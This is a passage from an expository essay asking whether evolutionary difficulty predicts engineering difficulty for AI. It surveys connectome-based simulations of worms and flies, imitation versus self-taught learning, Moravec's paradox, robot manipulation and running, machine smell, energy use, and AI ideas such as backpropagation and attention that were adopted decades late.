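In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. A model based on the wiring predicted the size of these responses worse than guessing the average would have. Even when the team adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements, agreement stayed poor. Some signals travel outside the synapses, as molecules that drift between cells. In mutant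 worms that lack one form of this signalling, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better, but still poorly.

Modellers have still made progress. The volunteer project OpenWorm has worked on a simulated worm since 2011. Its 2018 overview, *OpenWorm*, describes joining a model of the nervous system to a body that moves through fluid or gel. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simulated worm can crawl, but signals run only from its neurons to its body, so it can't react to what it touches.

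BAAIWorm (2024) closes that loop. It has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards food as real worms do. But its builders checked only five of the neuron models against electrical recordings, and they used an optimisation program to set the properties of the synapses. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers a smaller group of neurons involved in forward and backward movement. Researchers can compare its model with Randi and colleagues' measurements by stimulating the model's neurons in the same way.

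The worm is a reason for caution about copying, but it doesn't prove that copying can't work. Researchers had the worm's wiring for decades before they had the tools to record most of its neurons, and they still haven't recorded 90 percent of them at once. Part of the delay came from a lack of measurements that researchers could now collect.

### Flies in borrowed bodies

Maps have since become much larger and cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstruction cost about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

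| Mapped tissue | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Whole worm (1986) | about 300 | about 5,000 chemical synapses |
| Female fly brain (2024) | about 140,000 | about 50 million |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord (2026) | over 166,000 | 125 million |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex (2025) | about 120,000 | 523 million |

The fly's wiring turned out to be surprisingly informative. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons and gave them all the same properties. The voltage v of each neuron follows

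dv/dt = (g − (v − V<sub>rest</sub>)) / T,

where V<sub>rest</sub> is −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and g is the input from other neurons. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike changes g in the receiving neurons in proportion to the number of synapses, upwards or downwards depending on the predicted neurotransmitter, and the change then fades. The strength of a single synapse was the only number the team had to tune.

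When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's mouthpart fired. After they shuffled the connection strengths, that neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. They then used the model to predict which of 106 cell types would make a real fly extend its mouthpart. They predicted that 11 would, of which 10 did, and they missed 4 others. The predictions were 95 percent accurate, but predicting "no" for every cell type would have been 87 percent accurate.

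Correctly picking 10 of the 14 active types is better evidence than the overall score. Experiments also confirmed the model's new prediction that a group of taste neurons, which researchers had thought attractive, would suppress feeding. Of the 164 predictions the team tested, 91 percent were correct, or 84 percent excluding the 106 cell types.

The model's mistakes reflect what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting one has no effect unless another input is driving it. The model also doesn't include hunger, learning or chemical signals that act at a distance. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes running a fly connectome of about 140,000 neurons on brain-inspired chips, so computing power is not the main obstacle.

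In March 2026 Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's announcement that a complete brain emulation was producing several behaviours. The virtual fly walked to food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest result. The brain model influenced the body through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turned those commands into leg movements. The team chose the links between neurons and movements by hand, and the fly's simulated vision had little effect on its behavior.

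Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence of a faithful brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports a demonstration two weeks after Eon's announcement, in which a network based on a worm's connectome controlled a virtual fly's body. If training can make a worm's connectome control a fly's body, then success with a fly's connectome is little evidence that the model reproduces the fly's brain. Mineault found similar problems in fly-brain demonstrations that spread online in September 2026. In one, a virtual fly played the video game *Beat Saber*, but its creator had trained it on a single track and it couldn't play others.

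Those demonstrations used the new male map from *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026). The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers may need to invent fewer links between brain and legs. They may have to model more than the brain anyway, because another 2026 map suggests that many local circuits, rather than one central controller, coordinate what a fly does (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*).

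### Mouse cortex and the cost of a human map

Researchers have wiring maps of only fragments of mammalian brains. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) combines a map of more than 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons, with recordings of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse as it watched videos. The mapped volume is about 0.2 percent of the brain. In the companion paper, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, the team trained an artificial network to predict the recorded neurons' responses to new images. The network is a simulation in the strict sense because it learned from the neurons' responses and did not reproduce their wiring.

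Mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more because human neurons are larger and more intricate than a young zebrafish's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe modelling the whole human brain as out of reach. But mapping costs have already fallen more than a hundredfold, so today's price is a poor guide to what will be possible in a few decades.

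A static map may also leave out the rules by which a brain learns, which are what AI engineers most want. Mineault notes that wiring largely determines what a fly's brain does, whereas much of what mammalian cortex does depends on learning. A mammal's connectome records the results of one animal's learning but not the rules that changed its synapses. Researchers can sometimes recover such rules by combining the wiring with other data. Januszewski and Jain cite a 2026 study that did this for an elephantnose fish's hindbrain to explain how the fish learns to predict sensory signals.

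### Learning from what people write

Training on human text copies the behaviour of evolved minds without copying their brains. A language model learns to predict what people wrote, and some robots learn similarly from recordings of people performing tasks. This is much easier than mapping a brain, because people have already recorded the behaviour for their own purposes.

If language or abstract thought depended on a hard step, a model can learn many of the products of that step from text, including grammar, arithmetic and arguments that took centuries to work out. The evolutionary accident that made them possible doesn't have to happen again. Children likewise learn arithmetic without having to invent it. But apes raised among people have learned hundreds of signs or symbols without acquiring anything close to adult grammar, so exposure is not enough for every learner. A network that acquires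 grammar must therefore have some learning ability that apes lack, or make up for its absence with far more data.

The objection is that many different processes can produce the same behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on one person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't mention, it would probably invent an answer. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Text by millions of people contains vastly more, but it records mostly finished thoughts, with few of the failed attempts and revisions behind them.

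Imitation can also leave a system unable to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose an imitator errs with a small probability ε at each step, and an error takes it into situations that no demonstration covers, where it keeps failing. An error at step t spoils the remaining T − t steps, so over T steps the expected number of bad steps is about

εT<sup>2</sup>/2.

If a learner copying an expert has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step and never recovers from an error, it will take about 5 bad steps in 100 on average, compared with 0.1 if it recovers immediately. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010, and later methods reduce it by having an expert show the learner what to do after it makes a mistake.

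A model can learn to copy outputs without memorising them. There are about eight billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and most of their sums appear nowhere in any text, so a model that reliably adds unfamiliar pairs must have learned some procedure, though not necessarily the human one. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 113. It had been shown the right answers but no method, and had learned a general one that turned the numbers into waves and combined them using trigonometric identities.

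### Learning without human examples

One way to separate learning ability from imitation is to train systems without human examples. An early case was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017), which learned the board game Go only by playing itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A similar network that DeepMind trained on expert games was better at predicting experts' moves but worse at playing, so in Go, copying people closely was not the best way to match or exceed them.

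Recent systems have extended this beyond board games. In 2022, OpenAI taught a program to play the video game *Minecraft* using 70,000 hours of videos of people playing. Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in 2025 that their program Dreamer had learned to find diamonds, a long task in the same game, without any human demonstrations. The researchers still guided Dreamer by rewarding it for each of 12 milestones on the way, such as making a wooden pickaxe.

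For reasoning in language, the evidence is more mixed. DeepSeek's R1-Zero (2025) improved from about 16 percent to 71 percent on a mathematics competition through trial and error, with no human-written solutions in that stage of training. But it started from a model that had already been trained on trillions of words. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared several models before and after this kind of trial-and-error training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved as many problems or more when allowed hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the extra training mostly made existing abilities more reliable, at least for the models and methods tested. Gan and Isola's random search, which worked well only around large trained models, also depended on earlier imitation.

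Some reasoning develops without human text. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) has only 7 million parameters, yet it solved about 45 percent of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. However, it learned from puzzles that people designed, and it can't do anything else. Michael Hu and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model on artificial strings with nested, language-like structure. The model then needed a third less training text overall to reach the same accuracy in predicting English. Artificial data can therefore give a model some of the general preparation it would otherwise get from human text, but couldn't teach it what English words mean.

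Engineers can also search for a better learning rule directly. Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues (2025) had a program adjust the learning rule used by many game-playing agents and keep the changes that helped them score more. On a standard set of Atari games, the resulting rule outperformed those that researchers had designed by hand. It also worked well in games that played no part in its discovery. The search required games that kept score, but no recordings of people or map of a brain.

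## Abilities common in animals and hard for machines, and the reverse

Animals provide working examples of many abilities besides thinking, and engineers have matched some much sooner than others. Computers overtook people at arithmetic in the 1940s, but no robot yet does a household's laundry reliably. Evolutionary difficulty would be a useful guide to AI if the same things were easy for evolution and for engineers. Moravec's comparison with flight suggested that they are, but he later described a pattern closer to the opposite.

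### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this to evolutionary age, since the sensory and motor parts of the human brain contain a billion years of experience of the world, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, reasoning seems especially difficult only because people have not yet mastered it.

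In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) argues that for an ability to be hard for machines to match, it must be ancient and doing it better must have raised fitness a great deal. Basic communication is ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. An animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species does it badly, so selection on communication was weak. Erdil also suggests that the paradox surprises people because we tend to call a task easy when most people do it about equally well, and selection has made nearly everyone good at seeing and walking.

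In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. He points out that a test would need a fair sample of tasks and a measure of how hard each is for people and for machines. AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, because these are dull, or tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, because there is so little progress to report.

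Leaving out those two groups can create a paradox out of nothing. Suppose a list contains a tasks that are easy for both, b that are easy only for people, c that are easy only for machines and d that are hard for both. A standard measure of correlation for such a list is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Suppose a list has ten tasks of each of four kinds: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. The correlation φ between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is then zero, so one doesn't predict the other. If the list leaves out the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, φ is −1, meaning that every task on it that is easy for people is hard for machines, and the reverse.

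### Four kinds of ability

Comparing engineers with evolution can lead to the same mistake, so the table has a cell for each combination. The numbers in brackets are counts of known independent origins.

| | Engineers have done it | Engineers still struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved at least three times | Powered flight (4), electric shocks (6), producing light (dozens) | Handling varied objects (at least 4), C4 photosynthesis (more than 60) |
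| Evolved once or never | Exact calculation (1), radio (0) | Self-reproduction from raw materials (1), power from nuclear fusion (0) |

The number of times an ability has evolved is a better guide to its evolutionary difficulty than the number of species that have it, because a million species can inherit an ability that arose once by a lucky accident. The time this took also matters. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats over about 350 million years, whereas C4 photosynthesis, the kind that maize uses, has evolved about once every half a million years over roughly 30 million years. Both measures are rough, because they depend on how many lineages were in a position to evolve the ability and on how much skill is required to count as having it. For example, other primates' hands, parrots' feet, elephants' trunks and octopuses' arms can all handle objects, but none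 of them can do everything a human hand can.

C4 photosynthesis is probably the clearest example of something that evolved easily but is still hard to engineer. An international project has been trying to give it to rice since about 2008. By 2021 researchers had put five of its enzymes into rice plants, but only a little carbon took the new route. The full system also needs changes to the leaf's anatomy and to which cells make which enzymes. David Heckmann and colleagues modelled its evolution in 2013 and found that almost every step would have made the plant grow better, so selection could build the system gradually. Engineers have to work out all the parts of the finished system, which is complicated.

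### Running and handling objects

Until recently, running seemed to fit Moravec's explanation well. In 2024 the roboticist Samuel Burden and colleagues asked why animals could outrun robots. Robophilosophy's *Why Animals Can (Still) Outrun Robots* quotes their finding that engineered motors, frames, sensors and other parts mostly equalled or beat biological ones. Burden's team concluded that animals had the advantage because their parts worked together better.

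By August 2026 a humanoid robot had run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, against Usain Bolt's 9.58. The best robot at the previous year's games took more than 12, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that another robot, navigating autonomously, ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human record. These robots ran on prepared courses, and one lost its balance and crashed just after finishing. The 100-metre robot was also slower than a cheetah that has covered the distance in under 6 seconds. Still, running is an ancient ability that must have been under strong selection, and it did not stay hard for machines for long.

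Robots are much worse at handling objects. *RoboDojo* (2026) tested ten control programs with real robot arms on 18 tasks, such as hanging mugs and putting the cap on a pen. The best program succeeded in 12.8 percent of its attempts. Experienced people operating the same arms by remote control succeeded every time, so the failures came from the programs rather than the arms. In simulation, the best program scored 8.8 percent in July 2026, while people scored 76 percent. By December a newer program had reached 36 percent, as the Chinese news site 环球网 reported in *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

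Robot hands with fingers are harder to control than simple grippers. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *HandsOn*, recorded 18,000 human demonstrations in simulation and used them to train programs on 50 tasks. The best program trained on all the tasks succeeded 29.1 percent of the time. Many attempts failed after the hand had reached the object. For example, closing the grip pressed a button too early, or the hands turned two knobs to the right settings but didn't keep them there. Programs also do worse in unfamiliar conditions. In *X2Real* (2026), one program's success rate dropped from 53.9 to 34.3 percent when the scenes differed from those in its training.

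Part of the problem is that nobody has a stock of recorded movements comparable to the text on the internet. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) describes a shared collection of more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. If they average 11 seconds, like the demonstrations in *HandsOn*, they total about 3,100 hours, roughly as long as a baby is awake in its first year. But private collections are much larger. The company Generalist AI said in 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of handling objects in the real world, about as long as a middle-aged person has been awake. So a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, and robots probably also learn less from each hour than children do.

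For some tasks the hardware is the obstacle. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, thought its robot couldn't turn a dress shirt right side out because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve. The same robot learned to turn a sock inside out from about 8 hours of data. A human-sized robot hand is likely to be fragile, expensive or both, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026). Economic incentives have also played a part. Factories can often arrange for parts to arrive in predictable positions, so for decades their owners had little reason to pay for robots that could handle objects in unpredictable positions, such as clothes in a laundry basket.

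The gap may close quickly. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that one general model matched models trained for particular tasks, and that it folded laundry on a type of robot it had no laundry data for. But companies choose which demonstrations to publish, and independent tests have found less favorable results.

### Smell

Insects and vertebrates detect odours with unrelated families of receptor proteins, so their sense of smell appears to have evolved at least partly independently. Engineers have made good progress on algorithms for machine smell. In 2023 Brian Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on about 5,000 molecules to predict a molecule's smell from its structure. For 53 percent of 400 new molecules, the network came closer to the average description given by a panel of trained people than the typical panel member did.

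Sensors are the bigger difficulty. In 2020 Melanie Anderson and colleagues built a small drone that could track a smell to its source, but they used a live moth's antenna as the sensor because artificial ones were slower and less sensitive. Nik Dennler and colleagues have since built an electronic nose that can tell apart odour puffs lasting tens of milliseconds. It did this with a handful of known smells, whereas a dog has to pick one scent out of a mixture of hundreds. Laboratory instruments can analyse such mixtures accurately, but they are bulky and often take minutes.

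The remaining gap between artificial and animal noses is therefore mostly in materials, and weak demand has probably prolonged it. Phone makers have bought billions of cameras and microphones, which made both cheap. No product has created similar demand for artificial noses, and police can use dogs instead.

### Learning from few examples

*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) estimates that a child hears about 100 million words by age 12. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is roughly 110,000 times as many.

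Learning grammar takes much less text than that. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the BabyLM Challenge, a contest begun in 2023 to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. In the first year, the winning model scored higher on average on tests of grammar and sentence understanding than a model trained on trillions of words. These small models don't quite match a child, because they are often trained on the same text ten times or more, while a child hears most sentences once. They also store far less information about the world than large models.

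Yann LeCun has argued that children also take in a great deal of data through their eyes. The two optic nerves together have about two million fibres. If each carries one byte per second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, roughly twice as much as the text used to train Llama 3. But blind children also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't explain how children learn from so few words.

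That leaves the learning algorithm, including whatever evolution built into it. Erdil reaches a similar conclusion by estimating that a brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the age of 30. This is less than the largest AI training runs, and the brain also learns from less data, so it must use better methods for at least some tasks. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) warns that BabyLM models train on so little text that their built-in assumptions dominate what they learn. This makes the models doubtful evidence about how children learn, but it is more encouraging for engineers because it suggests that the right assumptions can replace a lot of data. Companies had little reason to look for such assumptions while they could collect trillions of words cheaply.

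### Twenty watts

Erdil estimates that the brain performs between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, a range that includes the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. The chip draws up to 700 watts and the brain about 20, so the chip uses roughly 35 times as much power for similar work. Because the estimate of the brain's speed spans such a wide range, the true ratio for the same amount of work could be anywhere from about 4 to 350.

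The energy gap is much wider for training. A brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in 30 years. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. On H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed, that would take around 240 gigawatt-hours before cooling, about 46,000 times what the brain uses. Most of the difference comes from the number of operations, so it has as much to do with algorithms as with chips.

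Once trained, a model can use less energy than a brain to write an answer. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. Many people would need longer than that to write the answer. Long agent tasks use far more energy, but the energy used to train one model is also shared across millions of users, whereas every person has to learn to read separately.

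Some of the remaining gap is physical. Chips spend much of their energy moving numbers between memory and processor, while a synapse stores its strength where it acts. The incentive to close this gap has also been modest, because electricity is a small part of the cost of using a chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running an H100 for four years costs about $2,000, compared with roughly $30,000 for the chip. Energy use matters more for an animal, which would starve if its brain needed 35 times as much food.

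### Repair and reproduction

All animals can heal some wounds, and a salamander can regrow a leg. Robots can already recover some function after damage. Antoine Cully and colleagues showed in 2015 that a six-legged robot with a damaged leg could find a new way to walk in less than two minutes by trying movements from a large set it had prepared in simulation. The leg stayed broken, however. Regrowing it would take material that can carry supplies to the damage and rebuild itself there, as living tissue does, and for most owners replacing the leg is cheaper.

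Self-reproduction is similar, because the logic is easy but making the parts is hard. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out that a self-copying machine needs a description of itself, a part that builds from the description and a part that copies it. Programs such as those in Avida copy themselves easily. The RepRap, a 3D printer from 2008, could print many of its own plastic parts, but people had to supply the motors and electronics and assemble it. A bacterium makes all its parts from a few simple chemicals. Modern machines depend on thousands of specialised factories, which is usually so much cheaper that few companies would want a machine that made everything itself.

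Every species can reproduce itself, but self-reproduction is among the rarest abilities if we count separate origins instead of species, because all known life shares one ancestor. It may have been extremely hard for evolution to start, though easy to improve afterward.

### Research-level calculation

People are the only animals that do algebra, and machines now do it very well. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right when it could search the web and run programs, at an average cost of $2.33. Without the web it got 46. In several cases the physicists first marked its answer wrong and then found errors in their own solutions.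 The one problem it missed was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the other four agents solved it either.

In *HandsOn*, by contrast, a GPT-6 model controlling a robot hand succeeded in 5.2 percent of attempts at the 50 tasks. The comparison is unfair in one way, since the model had no training on those tasks but presumably a great deal in physics. Chandra and colleagues think that the leading models have memorised large parts of the research literature. This difference in training also partly explains the result, because far more has been written about calculations in physics than about how to hold a mug.

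Narayanan would reply that success on such problems does not show a general ability to reason. In his essay he distinguishes closed tasks, which have fixed rules and quick feedback, from open ones such as law or scientific research. He thinks AI systems cannot reliably check their work on open tasks, and he doubts that reasoning is a single skill. AI agents have since solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, so closed tasks must include some very hard ones. Chandra and colleagues partly agree with Narayanan. Solving their problems means applying known techniques, and they report from experience, without measurements, that current agents have poor taste in choosing problems and are slow to switch to an easier one when stuck.

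Other tests also find more mistakes. In *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five models fully solved 49 to 68 percent of problems that required them to derive published results in theoretical physics. The range was 19 to 74 percent when the problems changed the theoretical conditions and the models had no reference material. Even with tools, the models still made conceptual errors and left out arguments. Some of the difference may arise because *PHYRD* grades each part of a solution, while *TheoPhysEval* checks only the final answer.

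### Choosing the examples differently

The table's cases were picked to fill all four cells, so they can't show how many abilities belong in each. A fairer test starts from a list drawn up for another purpose, such as the five traditional senses. Machines are good at recognising objects and speech, but they lag in smell, taste and touch. Cheap cameras and microphones, and the billions of photographs and recordings people made with them, can explain this difference. Evolutionary age can't, because all five senses are hundreds of millions of years old. Narayanan notes that vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until neural networks suddenly improved at it around 2012.

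The results are also mixed for Carter's candidate hard steps. Engineers haven't matched the origin of life, since nobody has made a living cell from simple chemicals. They can do the job of another candidate, photosynthesis that splits water, with a solar panel and an electrolyser. Together these store more than 10 percent of the sunlight's energy as hydrogen, while most crops store 1 or 2 percent. Engineers can also reproduce sex, in the sense of mixing two sets of instructions, with a few lines of code.

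Erdil's forecast from December 2024 is better evidence for Moravec's view. He expected AI to automate parts of mathematics, research and software engineering before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, and so far this looks right. But the trend was already visible when he wrote, and he also based the forecast on how much training data each kind of work had. Someone who ignored evolution and counted only the available text and code would have predicted roughly the same order.

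Evolutionary difficulty is therefore a poor guide to engineering difficulty. Research-level calculation is a good counterexample to the rule that whatever is hard for evolution is hard for engineers. The opposite rule, premise 3′, says only that what evolves easily will not be extremely difficult to engineer, so C4 rice and robot hands may not refute it if they turn out to be merely slow to develop. Even so, C4 photosynthesis evolved 60 times, yet it has not been quick to engineer. It is more informative to ask whether engineers have suitable parts, enough data, an easy way to check the results and customers who will pay for a particular ability. Machines might reason well long before they can fold a shirt, even if human reasoning needed a lucky accident to evolve.

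## Ideas in AI research that came late

Engineers can have suitable parts for a long time before anyone combines them. People cast alloys and built canals before they had wheeled vehicles. Several ideas behind today's AI systems, each simple enough to describe on a page, were decades old when most researchers took them up. If researchers can neglect such simple ideas for decades, a missing idea could delay AI even if building it requires no complex design.

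An idea's delay here means the time from the year when someone could have stated and tested it to the year when researchers generally adopted it. Both years are matters of judgement. The table counts each delay from a known early version of the idea, or from the first year when a fair test was possible if that came later, so the true delays may be longer. An idea may have been delayed because it was hard to find, because the hardware or data needed to make it useful was missing, or because researchers followed fashion and funding elsewhere.

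| Idea | Testable by | Adopted | Delay | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | 16 years | Fashion |
| Rectified linear units | 1986 | 2011 | 25 years | Fashion |
| Residual connections | 1988 | 2015 | 27 years | Hardware and data |
| Attention and the transformer | 1991 | 2017 | 26 years | Hardware, then difficulty |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2021 | 6 years | Difficulty and fashion |
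| Reinforcement learning on written reasoning | 2022 | 2024 | 2 years | Little delay to explain |

### Backpropagation, which many people found

Without backpropagation, a researcher could change a network's parameters slightly, one at a time, to see how each affects the error. LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network had 9,760 parameters, so each training step would take 9,761 runs of the network. With backpropagation, each step takes the equivalent of about three runs.

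Backpropagation is an efficient use of the chain rule, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), control theorists were already applying it to systems with many stages in the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient general version in a master's thesis in 1970, without mentioning neural networks. Paul Werbos discussed using it for networks in 1974 and published an application in 1981. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular with a 1986 paper showing that the hidden layers of a network learned useful representations. According to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton later said in an interview that many people had invented it before that paper.

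Repeated invention is evidence that an idea was not hard to find, much as convergent evolution is evidence that a trait was not hard to evolve. Both kinds of evidence are weaker when the cases have a common origin. Related species may inherit features that make a trait easier to evolve, and these inventors had all learned calculus and control theory.

Hardware can't explain much of the wait before 1986 either. A network with nine parameters can learn the parity of two bits, which a single-layer network cannot. Training the nine-parameter network takes at most a few million arithmetic operations, which a large computer of 1970 could do in seconds or minutes.

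The remaining explanation for backpropagation's late arrival is fashion. Frank Rosenblatt wrote about "back-propagating error correction" in 1962, but his artificial neurons switched abruptly between 0 and 1, so their slope was zero almost everywhere and there was no error signal to propagate. Replacing the switch with a smooth curve solves this, but physiologists believed that real neurons sent all-or-nothing signals, which made the change look wrong. Publicity also hurt Rosenblatt's network, the perceptron. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) says that the media and the scientists involved oversold it, and that interest cooled further after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on its limits in 1969. The 2014 overview calls it surprising in hindsight that a book about single-layer networks put people off networks in general, since researchers had already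 trained deeper ones. Werbos had trouble getting his work published.

### Two changes that take a line of code

After 1986 researchers could train networks with one or two hidden layers, but adding more often brought no benefit. The S-shaped curve that most of them used for each unit was part of the problem, because its slope is never more than one-quarter. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together, so ten layers can shrink the error signal to about a millionth, unless large weights make up for it. A rectified linear unit outputs

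max(0, x),

where x is its total input. Its slope is 1 whenever the unit is active, so the signal passes through undiminished.

Fukushima used rectified linear units in 1969, long before his neocognitron, but he did not train them by backpropagation. In 2011, Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio showed that these units let deep networks train well without a preliminary stage that researchers had thought necessary. The textbook *Deep Learning*, by Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and Aaron Courville, attributes the delay to a nearly superstitious belief that a function with a sharp corner was unsuitable because it has no defined slope at that point. The textbook also reports that rectification mattered even more on small datasets, where it helped more than training the hidden layers did. Researchers could therefore have noticed the benefit on much older computers.

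Residual connections are direct connections around each layer that keep the error signal from fading. Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock used similar shortcuts in 1988, in a small network that learned to tell two spirals apart. Kaiming He and colleagues made them standard in 2015, after comparing image classifiers of equal depth with and without them. With 18 layers, both versions misclassified about 27.9 percent of images. With 34 layers, the plain network's error rate rose to 28.5 percent, while the residual network's fell to 25.0 percent.

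So a researcher who could train only 18 layers would have seen no reason to keep the idea. Training 34 layers on more than a million photographs was far beyond the computers of 1988, and nobody had collected the photographs.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough, and others rediscovered many of his ideas a century later.

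Her main example is the neural network. Most of what a network does is multiply large matrices. The general-purpose processors of the 1980s and 1990s were good at complicated sequences of instructions but bad at this, because all the data had to pass through one channel between processor and memory. Graphics chips, built largely for video games, happened to be good at it. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. LISP and Prolog, the main languages of AI research until the mid-1990s, also favoured other approaches, since they suited logical rules much better than networks.

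Hooker's argument resembles the one Mills and colleagues make about oxygen, in which each evolutionary step had to wait for a suitable environment. Both arguments explain why a step could not have come earlier, but not why it was delayed once conditions allowed it. Deep networks needed suitable chips to succeed, but the rectified linear unit worked on a small machine, so a lack of suitable chips does not explain its delay. Hooker also acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

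She warns that specialised chips now make unusual ideas more expensive to try. Capsule networks, which Hinton and colleagues designed to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that most researchers use. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so companies build for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, which could crowd out text diffusion because the hardware suits them. This is path dependence, in which an early success shapes the conditions its rivals face.

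### Old and new methods at the same scale

Rerunning old methods on modern machines can partly separate a good idea from good timing. For language models the most useful comparison is between the transformer and the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which it replaced. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. Attention instead gives each word i a weighted average of information from the other words,

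Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>,

where v<sub>j</sub> is the information that word j offers and w<sub>ij</sub> is a learned measure of its relevance to word i. Jürgen Schmidhuber described a closely related mechanism in 1991. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio added attention to a word-by-word translation network in 2014, and the transformer of 2017 dropped the word-by-word reading, which lets a chip process all the words of a training text at once.

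*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this estimate, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), removed recent improvements from a small transformer one by one and measured how much extra computation it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they had not tested, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

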